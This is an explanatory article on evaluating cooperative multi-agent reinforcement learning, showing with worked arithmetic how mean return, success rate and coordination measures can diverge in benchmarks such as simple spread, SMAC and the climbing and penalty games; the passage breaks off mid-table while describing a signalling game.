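# When reward misleads about multi-agent coordination, and how success conditions compare

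## What reward, success and coordination each measure

In a cooperative multi-agent task, two or more agents act in one environment and share one objective. The agents may be warehouse robots, video game units or programs that run on language models. Most research on such tasks belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the task ends or time runs out. Researchers usually score a team by the reward it collects per episode.

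### Several agents, partial views, one reward

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) uses the example of two robots that cooperate to push a box. Messages take time that the robots could spend pushing, so it can be better to communicate rarely. Between messages, each robot must choose its actions based on what its own sensors detect. The paper describes a model for problems of this kind, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

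At each step of the model, the world is in some state (where the robots and the box are, for example). Each agent receives an observation, which may cover only part of the state, and all the agents choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. All the agents then receive the same reward, a single number. Amato (2024) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the shared reward makes the problem cooperative, while the local observations make its execution decentralised.

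An agent's local policy is its rule for turning everything it has observed and done so far into its next action. A joint policy, written π, is a set of local policies, one per agent. Its value is the reward that the team can expect to collect from the start of an episode:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with one term for each step up to the horizon H

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the set of actions that the agents take at that step, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Amato notes that an endless task needs discounting, while one with a fixed number of steps can typically do without it (γ = 1). The sum inside the brackets is the return of an episode, and J is the mean return. In practice, evaluators estimate J by running the team many times and averaging the returns.

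This definition does not include a goal, so whatever the designer wants the team to achieve has to enter through the reward. A designer could give one point when the box arrives and nothing otherwise, but a team that starts from random behaviour may never earn that point. Exhaustive search is not much help either. By Amato's way of counting, two agents with two actions and two possible observations each, in a task of only four steps, have 32,768 local policies apiece and so just over a billion joint policies. Bernstein and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve the general problem in polynomial time, even for two agents. So designers settle for teams that have learned imperfectly, and they often aid the learning with shaped reward, which rewards progress towards the goal in addition to, or in place of, reaching it. The return then reflects both finishing and getting part of the way.

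### Three questions about an episode

Suppose two robots have to get a heavy crate out of a storeroom. They earn ten points when the crate passes through the door, and one point for every metre they move the lighter boxes towards the door. An observer could ask three questions about an episode.

How many points did the team score? That is the return.

A success condition is a yes-or-no test of whether an episode reached the intended joint goal, such as whether the crate left the room. The success rate p is the share of episodes that meet the condition. The evaluator has to choose the condition, since the Dec-POMDP does not contain one. An evaluator who also required all the boxes to leave the room would get a lower p from the same episodes. The test is also coarse, since it counts a crate stuck on the threshold the same as a crate that nobody touched.

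Determining whether the robots completed the task by working together requires a process measure, which is a count or rate that describes how the agents interacted. Examples are the number of steps in which both robots pushed the crate and the number of times they blocked each other. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) distinguishes what a team achieves from how its agents coordinate to achieve it, and measures coordination from the record of the agents' actions.

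The reward a team earns may not show whether it succeeded or coordinated, but *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) comes close to saying that it does. It says that when all agents receive a common reward, choosing a metric is easy because "there is only one option", the value of that reward over an episode, "or equivalently the common win/success rate". *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022), which examined evaluation practice in 75 papers, similarly takes a shared reward to mean that an evaluator has only one return value to track.

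This is partly right, because a common reward removes a problem that arises in mixed-motive games. Du and colleagues are contrasting team games with these games, in which each agent has its own reward and the evaluator must decide whose interests to count and how to add them up. But "equivalently" is a stronger claim, which we can test with simple algebra.

### When return and success rate agree

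Split a team's episodes into those that met the success condition and those that did not. Let m_S be the mean return of the successful episodes and m_F the mean return of the failed ones. Then

J = p·m_S + (1 − p)·m_F

This is only the rule for averaging over two groups, so it holds for any task and any reward, and it holds exactly for the averages in a finite sample as well as for the expectations. (A team that never succeeds has no m_S, and its J is simply m_F.) The same identity in another arrangement is

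J = m_F + p·(m_S − m_F)

If m_S and m_F are the same for every team being compared, and m_S is larger than m_F, then J rises linearly with p. Ranking teams by return therefore gives the same order as ranking them by success rate, and anyone who knows the two means can convert one measure into the other. This is the situation in which Du and colleagues are right. In the simplest case, the reward is one point for success and zero for everything else, without discounting, so m_S is 1, m_F is 0, and J equals p.

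But m_S and m_F depend on how a team plays as well as on the scoring rules, so two teams need not have the same values. In the storeroom, an imaginary Team A gets the crate out in 60% of its episodes and moves the boxes a total of four metres per episode, whether or not the crate leaves. Its successes therefore return 14 points and its failures 4. An imaginary Team B gets the crate out in only 40% of its episodes but moves the boxes more, so its successes return 20 points on average and its failures 9.

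| | Success rate p | Mean return of successes m_S | Mean return of failures m_F | Mean return J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.6 | 14 | 4 | 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10 |
| Team B | 0.4 | 20 | 9 | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 9 = 13.4 |

Team A has the higher success rate, but team B's average return is 3.4 points higher. Team B's success rate is 0.2 lower, and team A's successes return 10 points more on average than its failures, so this difference lowers team B's return by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Team B's successes return 6 points more on average than team A's, which adds 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points at team B's success rate of 0.4. Its failures return 5 points more than team A's, which adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 points.

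Either advantage alone would have been enough. If team B's failures returned 4 points, like team A's, its mean return would still be 10.4. If its successes returned only 14 points and its failures 9, the mean would be 11. Within each team, a success returns much more than a failure, so the reward does not look perverse until the teams are compared and the reversal appears.

Teams can also have the same mean return but different success rates. A third team that succeeds in 20% of its episodes, and earns 14 points for a success and 9 for a failure, has a mean return of 10, the same as team A, which succeeds in 60%.

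The reversal does not by itself show that return is the wrong measure. J is the quantity that agents in a Dec-POMDP are meant to maximise, and someone who wants a tidier storeroom might sensibly prefer team B. Which team is better depends on why the reward includes points for the boxes. If the designer values moving a box one metre a tenth as much as removing the crate, then team B is better, and the success condition leaves out something of value. If the designer cares only about the crate and added those points so that the robots would learn to approach the door, then team B is better only at earning points meant as a training aid. The number 13.4 is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to know what the reward is for before treating a higher return as a better team.

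Discounting can make mean return and success rate rank teams differently, even when teams are rewarded only for reaching the goal. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a team receives one point at the step when the crate leaves. A team that always finishes at step 100 has a mean return of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A team that finishes at step 20 in half of its episodes, and never in the other half, has a mean return of 0.5 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.41. The second team has the higher return because discounting favors speed. The designer may well intend this, but the success rate does not take speed into account.

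Failed episodes can even have higher returns than successful ones. If the episode ends as soon as the crate is out, an early success stops the team from collecting more reward from the boxes. With enough boxes in the room, a team can get a higher return by leaving the crate where it is. When a team's mean return is higher in failures (m_F) than in successes (m_S), raising its success rate while both means stay the same lowers its average return.

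### What return alone implies about success

Papers often report mean return without the success rate p. How much a reader can infer about p from the mean return depends on how much the returns of successes and failures overlap, and the identity gives exact limits.

Let every episode return at least R_min and at most R_max. Suppose first that no failed episode returns more than some value f, which lies below R_max. The mean over failures is then at most f, and the mean over successes is at most R_max, so J can be no larger than p·R_max + (1 − p)·f. Solving for p gives a floor:

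p ≥ (J − f) / (R_max − f)

Suppose also that no successful episode returns less than some value s, which lies above R_min. The mean over successes is then at least s, and the mean over failures is at least R_min, so J can be no smaller than p·s + (1 − p)·R_min. This gives a ceiling:

p ≤ (J − R_min) / (s − R_min)

A floor below 0 or a ceiling above 1 gives no information about p, which is a share and so always lies between 0 and 1. Tightening either limit requires further information, because p equals the floor for a team whose failures all return f and whose successes all return R_max, and equals the ceiling for a team at the opposite extremes.

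If the boxes in the storeroom are worth at most 12 points per episode, a failed episode returns between 0 and 12 points and a successful one between 10 and 22. Team B's mean return of 13.4 therefore implies a success rate of at least (13.4 − 12) / (22 − 12), or 14%, but doesn't rule out a rate of 100%. Team A's mean return of 10 is consistent with any success rate, since a team could score it by never moving the crate and collecting only boxes, or by removing the crate every time and ignoring the boxes.

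The arithmetic becomes more encouraging when progress pay is small. Call the bonus for the goal b and the most that progress can earn c, with no other reward and no discounting. The two limits reduce to

(J − c) / b ≤ p ≤ J / b

With a bonus of 10 and progress reward capped at 2, a mean return of 7 implies a success rate between 50% and 70%. It also follows from the formula that if one team's mean return exceeds another's by more than c, its success rate is higher. In the original storeroom c is 12 and team B leads by 3.4, so its lead is too small for this rule to apply. When c is zero, the lower and upper bounds on p are equal, and p = J / b. The claim that return and success rate are equivalent therefore holds when c is zero, and a benchmark's scoring rules determine how far it is from that case. A reader can often work out f and s from those rules without running any episodes.

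### Whether the agents worked together

None of these quantities measures whether the robots cooperate. Suppose one robot is strong enough to push the crate alone and does so while its partner stands in a corner. This team could have the same p, m_S and m_F as a pair that cooperates, and therefore the same J.

Du and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a learning algorithm. When one agent acts helpfully and another does not, an algorithm that learns from their single shared reward struggles to assign credit, because the reward does not identify whose action produced it. An evaluator who looks only at the total reward has no more information than the algorithm.

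In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) argue that researchers wrongly call an environment "cooperative" whenever its agents share a reward function, regardless of what the agents have to do for one another. A high return under a shared reward may reflect individual competence, habits that an agent developed with copies of itself, or real reliance on a teammate. They argue that evaluators must look at what the agents did to distinguish these, because the return does not.

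Some tasks can only be completed through cooperation. If the crate is too heavy for one robot, for example, both robots must have pushed in every success, so the success rate is also evidence of cooperation. The return still isn't, because each robot can earn points from the boxes on its own.

In other tasks the evaluator needs process measures, which can also be ambiguous. Molinghen and colleagues point out that a low score on a measure of cooperation can mean that the team failed to cooperate or that the task never required it. Cardei and colleagues note that agents with few conflicts may be coordinating well or may hardly be doing anything, so they read process measures alongside task outcomes and do not propose a single coordination score to replace return. Although Du and colleagues are confident about team games, they end their review by calling for standard measures of cooperativeness,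 because they found that most existing ones are specific to a particular task or method.

### Familiar and unfamiliar partners

Every quantity so far, including J and p, depends on the particular set of agents playing together, so replacing one partner may change all of these quantities.

In self-play, an evaluator tests an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. (The term also names the corresponding way of training.) In cross-play, the evaluator takes agents that different people or different training runs produced independently, and pairs them only at test time. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define the cross-play score of two agents i and j, in a task with two roles, as

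J(i, j) = ½ · E[ J(i in role 1, j in role 2) + J(j in role 1, i in role 2) ]

Averaging over both seatings matters because an agent may be good in one role and poor in the other.

The two scores can differ greatly when a task has several equally good conventions. For example, two robots that meet head-on in a corridor can pass if both keep right or both keep left, but they jam if one keeps right and the other keeps left. Suppose ten independent training runs each produce a pair of robots, and five pairs learn to keep right while five learn to keep left. In self-play, all ten pairs succeed every time. In cross-play, where robots from different runs are paired, each robot shares a convention with robots from only four of the nine other runs, so the success rate is 44%. Neither return nor success rate in self-play reveals this incompatibility.

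Researchers usually lay such results out as a grid with one row and one column per training run. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, pair runs of the same training method that differ only in their random seed, and take the mean of the off-diagonal cells as the cross-play score. They regard this score as a proxy that is easy to compute, since agents that cannot coordinate across seeds are unlikely to coordinate with agents from another method, let alone with people. But agents that do coordinate across seeds may rely on a habit that only agents from their method share, so the score can overstate how well they would coordinate with others. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) therefore reports cross-play within one training method separately from cross-play between methods.

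Reward, success and coordination diverge in actual benchmarks for several reasons. Rewards for partial progress can raise the return of a team that seldom finishes. A mean over many episodes can be fairly high even though the team breaks down completely in some of them. A mean over agents can rise because some agents finish while their teammates remain stuck. One capable agent can do all the work and earn the full team reward. A high score with a familiar partner may also depend on conventions that a new partner does not share.

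## Covering landmarks and winning StarCraft battles

Two widely used benchmarks reward a team for getting closer to its goal. In simple spread, agents move around a flat world and try to cover landmarks. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), they command soldiers in a small battle. Both scoring rules are public, so anyone can calculate how much reward a team could get without covering the landmarks or winning the battle.

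### Hovering near the landmarks

Simple spread has three agents and three landmarks by default, and an episode lasts 25 steps. Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, the documentation for the current version, defines a reward with two parts. At every step, all the agents receive

−(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

where d₁ is the distance from the first landmark to whichever agent is nearest to it, and likewise for the others. Each agent also loses one point when it collides with another agent. A landmark counts as covered when an agent is within 0.1 of it, but covering all three earns no bonus. An optional setting ends the episode at that moment.

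Suppose one team hovers 0.12 from every landmark for the whole episode and never collides. It receives −0.36 per step, so its return is −9, and it never covers a landmark. A second team stays 0.5 from every landmark for ten steps, then moves in to 0.05 and stays there for the other fifteen. Its return is 10 × (−1.5) + 15 × (−0.15) = −17.25, almost twice as far below zero as the first team's, even though it succeeded.

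The comparison favors the hovering team, which would need a lucky start to be that close at the first step. If it also starts 0.5 away and spends k steps there before moving in to 0.12, its return is −9 − 1.14k. This is still higher than −17.25 when k is 7 or less, so a team that stops short of the landmarks can outscore one that reaches them if it travels faster. Ending the episode on success doesn't put the successful team ahead of the original hovering team either. The successful team would stop at its eleventh step with a return of −15.15, which is better than −17.25 but still below −9.

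Two teams can also earn the same return when only one succeeds, because the reward adds up the three distances. A team that stays 0.08 from each landmark covers all of them and earns a return of −6. A team that stays 0.02 from two landmarks and 0.20 from the third also earns −6, but it leaves the third landmark uncovered for the whole episode.

The collision penalty makes hovering more attractive. Reducing the distance from 0.12 to 0.05 at all three landmarks gains 0.21 points per step, while a single collision subtracts a full point from an agent's reward. At equal weights, one collision cancels the gain from almost five steps of complete coverage.

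The figure of −9 depends on how the environment weights the two parts of the reward. By default, the distance and collision parts each have a weight of one half, so each agent in the hovering team would receive −4.5. A researcher who adds up the three agents' returns would report −13.5. Collisions also make the agents' rewards differ, so the default version is not quite the common-reward problem that the Dec-POMDP describes.

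OpenRL's *simple spread* reproduces a function that collects evaluation statistics, including the number of landmarks with an agent closer than 0.1, so a researcher could report coverage with very little extra work. But the same function also checks each agent for collisions with itself. Because that distance is always zero, it records a collision for every agent at every step, even when no agents touch, which takes 25 points off each agent's total in a full episode.

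### A study that reports reward and coverage

Kamthan (2025), in *Learning to Lead Themselves*, trained three agents on simple spread and measured coverage as well as reward. Each agent had its own policy network and learned by proximal policy optimisation, a common method that limits how far a policy can change in one update. An episode counted as a success if each landmark had a different agent within 0.10 of it. This is slightly stricter than the documentation's rule, which lets one agent between two close landmarks cover both.

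Over five random seeds of 100 training episodes each, the mean success rate was 91%, with a spread of 3.5 percentage points. In the logs of failed episodes, two agents competed for the same landmark, or agents never settled on one, and some oscillated near landmarks at the edge of the world. Kamthan attributes many of these failures to the agents' starting positions. They are coordination failures because each agent could reach a landmark, but the three did not divide the landmarks among themselves. When two agents occupy one landmark, the team still earns nearly full reward for it, and the uncovered landmark reduces the reward only by its distance to the nearest agent.

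The reward results come from a different run, of 1,500 episodes, in which the average return levelled off at around −110. Kamthan suggests that continued exploration and contests over landmarks explain this ceiling, and links it to the 9% of episodes that failed. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the scoring rules. Over 25 steps, a return of −110 per agent is −4.4 per step. With the default weights and no collisions, each landmark would then be almost three units from its nearest agent on average, in a world two units wide. If −110 is instead the sum over three agents, the distance is about one unit, still far above 0.10. Collisions could account for some of the gap.

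The timing also differs between the reward and coverage runs. In the reward run, the agents acted almost randomly for the first 200 episodes and rarely covered all the landmarks, whereas in the coverage runs success rose from 45% to 85% within 25 episodes. So the study is useful for showing how the agents failed, but readers can't use it to predict the success rate at a given return.

The paper also writes the reward with squared distances, whereas OpenRL's code uses plain distances. Squaring would give an agent much less incentive to close the final gap to a landmark, because moving from a distance of 0.12 to 0.05 gains 0.07 points per landmark per step with plain distances but only about 0.012 with squared ones.

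### What a losing army can earn

Battles make the success condition less arbitrary, because the game itself has a winner. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, which is built on the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only within a fixed distance. The enemy army follows the game's scripted tactics. An episode ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat. The stated goal is to maximise the win rate, but by default the agents learn from a shaped reward for damage, kills and victory.

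Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, a lighter reimplementation of SMAC, give the default values. The team earns one point for each point of health or shield that it removes from an enemy, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The environment divides this by the total available and multiplies it by 20:

return = 20 × (damage + 10 × kills + 200 if the team wins) / (total enemy health and shields + 10 × number of enemies + 200)

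One of the smallest maps is 3m, where three Marines fight three Marines. d4marl's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* gives it a limit of 60 steps. A Marine in StarCraft II has 45 health points and no shield, so the total reward available is 135 + 30 + 200 = 365. A losing team can at best kill two Marines and leave the last with one health point. That earns 134 points for damage and 20 for kills, a total of 154, which gives a scaled return of 8.4.

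Every victory on this map has a return of exactly 20, because winning requires removing all the enemy's health and making every kill. So m_S in the earlier identity is the same for all teams, and only the win rate and the return from defeats can vary. Even so, a team that always loses by one health point has a higher average return (8.4) than a team that wins 40% of its battles and deals no damage in the others (8).

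The win bonus stays at 200 regardless of army size, so it is a smaller share of the total on larger maps. The same arithmetic gives the following limits for four maps where all the enemies are Marines. The last column applies the previous section's lower bound on the success rate to a mean return of 15.

| Map | Enemy Marines | Points available | Most a losing team can earn | The same, scaled to 20 | Lowest win rate consistent with a mean return of 15 |
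|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 365 | 154 | 8.4 | 57% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 6 | 530 | 319 | 12.0 | 37% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 11 | 805 | 594 | 14.8 | 5% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 30 | 1,850 | 1,639 | 17.7 | 0% |

On all four maps, a team with a mean return of 15 can have won at most 75% of its battles. These figures are limits, and an ordinary defeat leaves the enemy with more than one health point. But on the largest map, a team could average as much as 17.7 without ever winning. Averaging returns over several maps mixes these different scales, and the choice of maps can change which algorithm ranks first.

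The reward can also favour the worse tactic when the team loses. Samvelyan and colleagues describe focus fire, in which units attack one enemy together until it dies, as a crucial skill in these scenarios. A wounded enemy keeps shooting until it is killed. On 3m, a team that kills two Marines and never touches the third earns 90 + 20 = 110 points, or 6.0 after scaling. A team that spreads its fire and leaves each of the three Marines with one health point kills none of them but earns 132 points, or 7.2 after scaling.

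The difference between shaped reward and win rate can affect what agents learn, as well as how researchers score them. If some joint policy wins every time on a map like these, it earns the maximum return of 20, so maximising the shaped reward also maximises the win rate. When no team can be sure of winning, the policy with the highest return may not be the one that wins most often. On 3m, a risky tactic that wins half the battles and earns nothing in the rest would return 10 on average. A cautious tactic that wins 30% and earns 8 in each defeat would return 11.6, so an algorithm that maximises return would prefer it. On 5m_vs_6m, even the best algorithms that Samvelyan and colleagues tested stopped improving before they could win consistently.

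### Shields that grow back

Michalski and colleagues note that an episode's return might exceed the upper limit of 20 because some StarCraft units regain shields or health. Some units' shields regenerate when nobody has hit them for a while, and other units slowly regain health. The total in the denominator counts each health and shield point once, but a team is rewarded again for removing a regenerated point.

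On 3s_vs_5z, three ranged Stalkers face five Zealots, which fight at close range and have 100 health and 50 shield points each. The total available is 750 + 50 + 200 = 1,000, so shooting off one fully regenerated shield adds a point to the scaled return. Without regeneration, a losing team can earn at most 15.8. If it lets the Zealots recover five full shields during the fight and shoots them off again, the limit rises to 20.8, which is more than a team earns for a quick, clean victory.

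The problem may have gone beyond shooting the same shield twice. Ecosyste.ms' *oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, an index of activity in SMAC's code repository, lists a contributor's open proposal titled "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal". The proposal is evidence that the contributor saw a fault in the reward, but not that trained agents prolonged fights to exploit it.

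Stalling would be hard to recognise on 3s_vs_5z anyway. Samvelyan and colleagues explain that the only way to win there is to kite the Zealots (make them give chase while staying out of reach) and kill them one by one. This takes at least 100 steps, so a long fight with a high return could be good play or stalling, and a researcher would need the win rate to tell which.

### Progress pay that cancels out

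A designer can reward progress without changing which policy is best. The method is potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, with higher numbers for states that seem closer to the goal. When the environment moves from state s to state s′, the team receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra payments are

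[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹·[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens between every pair of neighbouring brackets (mathematicians say that the sum telescopes). All that remains is

γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Now let the designer set the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, including when time runs out. The first term disappears, and the mean return of any joint policy π becomes

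J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The agents do not influence the starting state, so the shift is the same for every joint policy and does not change how the policies rank.

Suppose the potential starts at 0, rises to 2 and then to 5, and the episode ends at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards are 1.8, 2.5 and −5. Their discounted sum is 1.8 + 2.25 − 4.05 = 0, so the final penalty cancels the team's earlier rewards.

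SMAC's reward lacks that last step. On the 3m map without discounting, the potential could be the damage dealt so far plus 10 for each kill. The agents would receive the same rewards during the battle as they do now, but would lose the whole amount at the end, leaving 200 points for a victory and nothing for a defeat, however close. Mean return before scaling would then be 200 times the win rate.

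The same scheme closes the loophole with shields. If the potential falls when a shield regenerates, the team loses those points and can only win them back by shooting the shield off again, so repeating the cycle earns nothing.

Simple spread's reward is further from this form, because it penalizes the team for its distance from the landmarks at every step rather than rewarding changes in distance. A designer could instead give one point for covering all the landmarks and use Φ = −(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) for shaping. If every landmark starts 0.5 from its nearest agent, Φ(s₀) is −1.5, and without discounting every team's return rises by 1.5. A team that succeeds in 91% of its episodes would have a mean return of 2.41. Another researcher who doubled the potential would report 3.91 for the same team. So even harmless shaping makes returns incomparable between papers unless they state the potential. Subtracting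 the shaping rewards before reporting is safer.

The argument extends to agents that have separate rewards. If each agent i has its own potential Φᵢ, shaping shifts its mean return by −E[Φᵢ(s₀)], regardless of the agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. Shaping shifts an agent's return by the same amount whether or not it makes such a change, so the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original.

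But a task can have several equilibria, and shaping can influence which one the agents learn. In the corridor example, keeping right and keeping left both remain equilibria after shaping, but the extra rewards may steer a pair of robots toward one or the other. The result also doesn't guarantee that imperfect learners will end up with the same policy as before. Designers add shaping because it changes what agents discover in limited training.

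### Why designers keep progress rewards

Designers have a good reason to accept a distorted return, because a reward that matches the win rate can be too sparse to learn from. SMAC's sparse option gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without discounting, the mean return is 2p − 1, where p is the win rate, so it ranks teams exactly as the win rate does. But a team that has never won learns nothing from this reward, like the robots that never deliver their box. If random play won one battle in 10,000, the team would need about 10,000 episodes on average to get its first win.

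Samvelyan and colleagues found that some scenarios are difficult even with rewards for damage and kills. All the algorithms they tested did poorly on the five hardest, and only QMIX made meaningful progress on two of them. The researchers suspect that the agents do not explore enough to find a winning strategy. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenges+* (Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced battles in which agents must work out intermediate tasks without direct reward for them. Recent algorithms did well in settings similar to the original SMAC but did poorly when their agents had to attack, even after much longer training.

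Researchers use "sparse" in different ways, so papers that claim to do without progress rewards need careful reading. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a dense SMAC reward with a sparse one. The sparse reward omits points for damage but still gives 10 for each enemy killed, so a team can earn reward without winning.

Simple spread also offers a curriculum to help agents learn, in which they first train without the collision penalty and face it only at a later stage. Returns from the two stages are not comparable, because a team that plays the same way scores lower once collisions are penalized.

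The defence of progress rewards is a sound argument about training, but it doesn't require evaluators to report the reward that the agents trained on. Samvelyan and colleagues train on the shaped reward, but pause every 10,000 steps to run 32 test episodes with exploration switched off and record the percentage of wins. They repeat the training five times and report the median.

Win rates have drawbacks. Over 32 episodes, the measured win rate of a team that truly wins half its battles will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. On a map where every algorithm wins 0%, the win rate is also the same for a team that is improving and one that has learned nothing. Damage and kills are informative there, as long as nobody presents them as success. Evaluating on wins can show that a team has learned to deal damage and get kills without winning, but the designer has to change the training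 reward to fix that.

### Winning without watching

A win rate in SMAC can reveal little about coordination. *SMACv2* (2022) tested policies that receive only the current time step, so they cannot react to enemies or teammates. These policies still won a non-trivial share of battles in many of the original scenarios. The paper concludes that SMAC has too little randomness, and hides too little from the agents, to require them to respond to what they observe. By then, the best algorithms also had near-perfect results on SMAC.

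SMACv2 therefore generates its scenarios procedurally and tests agents in settings they did not see in training. A memorised sequence of moves is much less useful when the battle changes, so a victory is better evidence that the agents responded to their situation. The benchmark achieves this by changing the task rather than the measure of success.

The original reward remains in use. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both state it with 10 points per kill and 200 per win, and the 2026 paper applies it to a harder set of maps called SMAC-Hard+. *Shapley Machine* (2025) gives 20 as the highest achievable return in each of its scenarios, but this limit does not strictly hold in the scenario with three Stalkers against five Zealots, because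 the Zealots' shields regenerate.

DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, changes the scoring itself. It subtracts the health that the team loses from the damage it deals, and awards 20 points per kill. Two teams that deal the same damage but lose different amounts of health would get equal returns under SMAC's default rule but different returns in DI-engine. Win rates would still be comparable between the two, as long as the battles were the same.

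Michalski and colleagues used returns to argue that SMAClite is a fair substitute for SMAC. They found that algorithms earned similar returns in both and ranked in the same order. Similar returns are weaker evidence of similar win rates than they appear, because agents can earn high returns on the larger maps even when they lose. But the researchers also inspected the agents' tactics and tested SMAClite-trained agents in SMAC without further training. Training in SMAClite improved the agents' returns in SMAC, which suggests that the two tasks require related skills.

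It is more doubtful whether those skills amount to cooperation in general. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared algorithms on tasks with no opposing team, including simple spread with more agents than usual. Many of the methods that lead on SMAC and on a simulated football benchmark could do worse than standard baselines on these tasks. They argue that battles reward skill at countering an opponent, such as surviving its attacks, and are a poor measure of joint exploration or the timing of shared actions.

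## Signalling games in which equal scores hide breakdowns

Average reward can be misleading even in games that give no reward for partial progress. A team that earns a moderate reward every time can have the same average as one that alternates between excellent results and breakdowns. Researchers study this with games small enough to check by hand.

### The climbing and penalty games

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) proposed two games that are still in use. In the climbing game, two agents simultaneously choose one of three actions each, and both receive the payoff for that pair of actions.

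| | B plays 0 | B plays 1 | B plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A plays 1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A plays 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both play 0. If both play 1 they get 7, and neither can gain by changing its action alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium.

Agents that learn by trial and error tend to miss the payoff of 11. If both start by choosing at random, agent A gets an average of −6.3 from action 0, −7.7 from action 1 and 3.7 from action 2. Agent B's averages are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both therefore drift to action 2, where the payoff is 5. B can raise it to 6 by switching to action 1, and A can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. After that, they reach 11 only if both switch to action 0 in the same round, and if only one switches they get −30. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the game as a test, and gives this penalty as the reason that many algorithms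 end up with safer choices.

The penalty game gives both agents a reward of 10 if they both play 0 or both play 2, and 2 if they both play 1. If one plays 0 and the other plays 2, they get a penalty k ≤ 0. All other combinations give 0. With a partner who plays at random, the average reward is (10 + k)/3 for action 0 and 2/3 for action 1, so action 1, the safe action, looks better once k is below −8.

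Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials at penalties between 0 and −100 and plotted how often the learners ended on one of the two best joint actions, which happened less often as the penalty grew harsher. *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Kapetanakis and Kudenko, 2002) judges its own method the same way and reports that its agents almost always found the best joint action.

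Average payoff would often have given the same information. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) has agents play these games for 25 steps per episode. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), the optimistic method gets a return of 275 on the climbing game, and the other methods get 175 or less. Returns of 275 and 175 are 11 and 7 per step, so a reader with the payoff table can tell which joint action the agents settled on.

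The average score is less informative when a team aims for the best result and sometimes fails. When the penalty k is −100, a pair that plays a best joint action in 93% of rounds and incurs the penalty in the other 7% averages about 2 points, the same as a pair that always plays safe.

Noise adds to the difficulty. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) discusses a climbing game in which the second-best joint action's payoff of 7 is the average of two equally likely payoffs. If those were 14 and 0, the second-best joint action would sometimes give a higher reward than the best one.

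Matignon and colleagues also point out that actions 0 and 2 are both good choices for each agent in the penalty game, since each belongs to one of the two best joint actions. But if the agents choose between them independently, half of the possible combinations incur the penalty. In a simpler game with two equally good joint actions, Claus and Boutilier found that pairs settled on each in about half of the trials, so agents from different trials would often clash if paired, like the robots in the corridor.

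### Cat and Dog

Hayler and colleagues put language models in the position of such strangers. In their simplest game, Cat and Dog, Alice sees an animal that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall with a light bulb that Alice controls. She moves first, and he then either guesses the animal or bails out.

| Alice's move | Bob's move | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bails out | None, because the game ends | 1 |
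| Removes the wall | Names the animal he can now see | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Leaves the light off or turns it on | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Leaves the light off or turns it on | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Leaves the light off or turns it on | Bails out | 0.5 |

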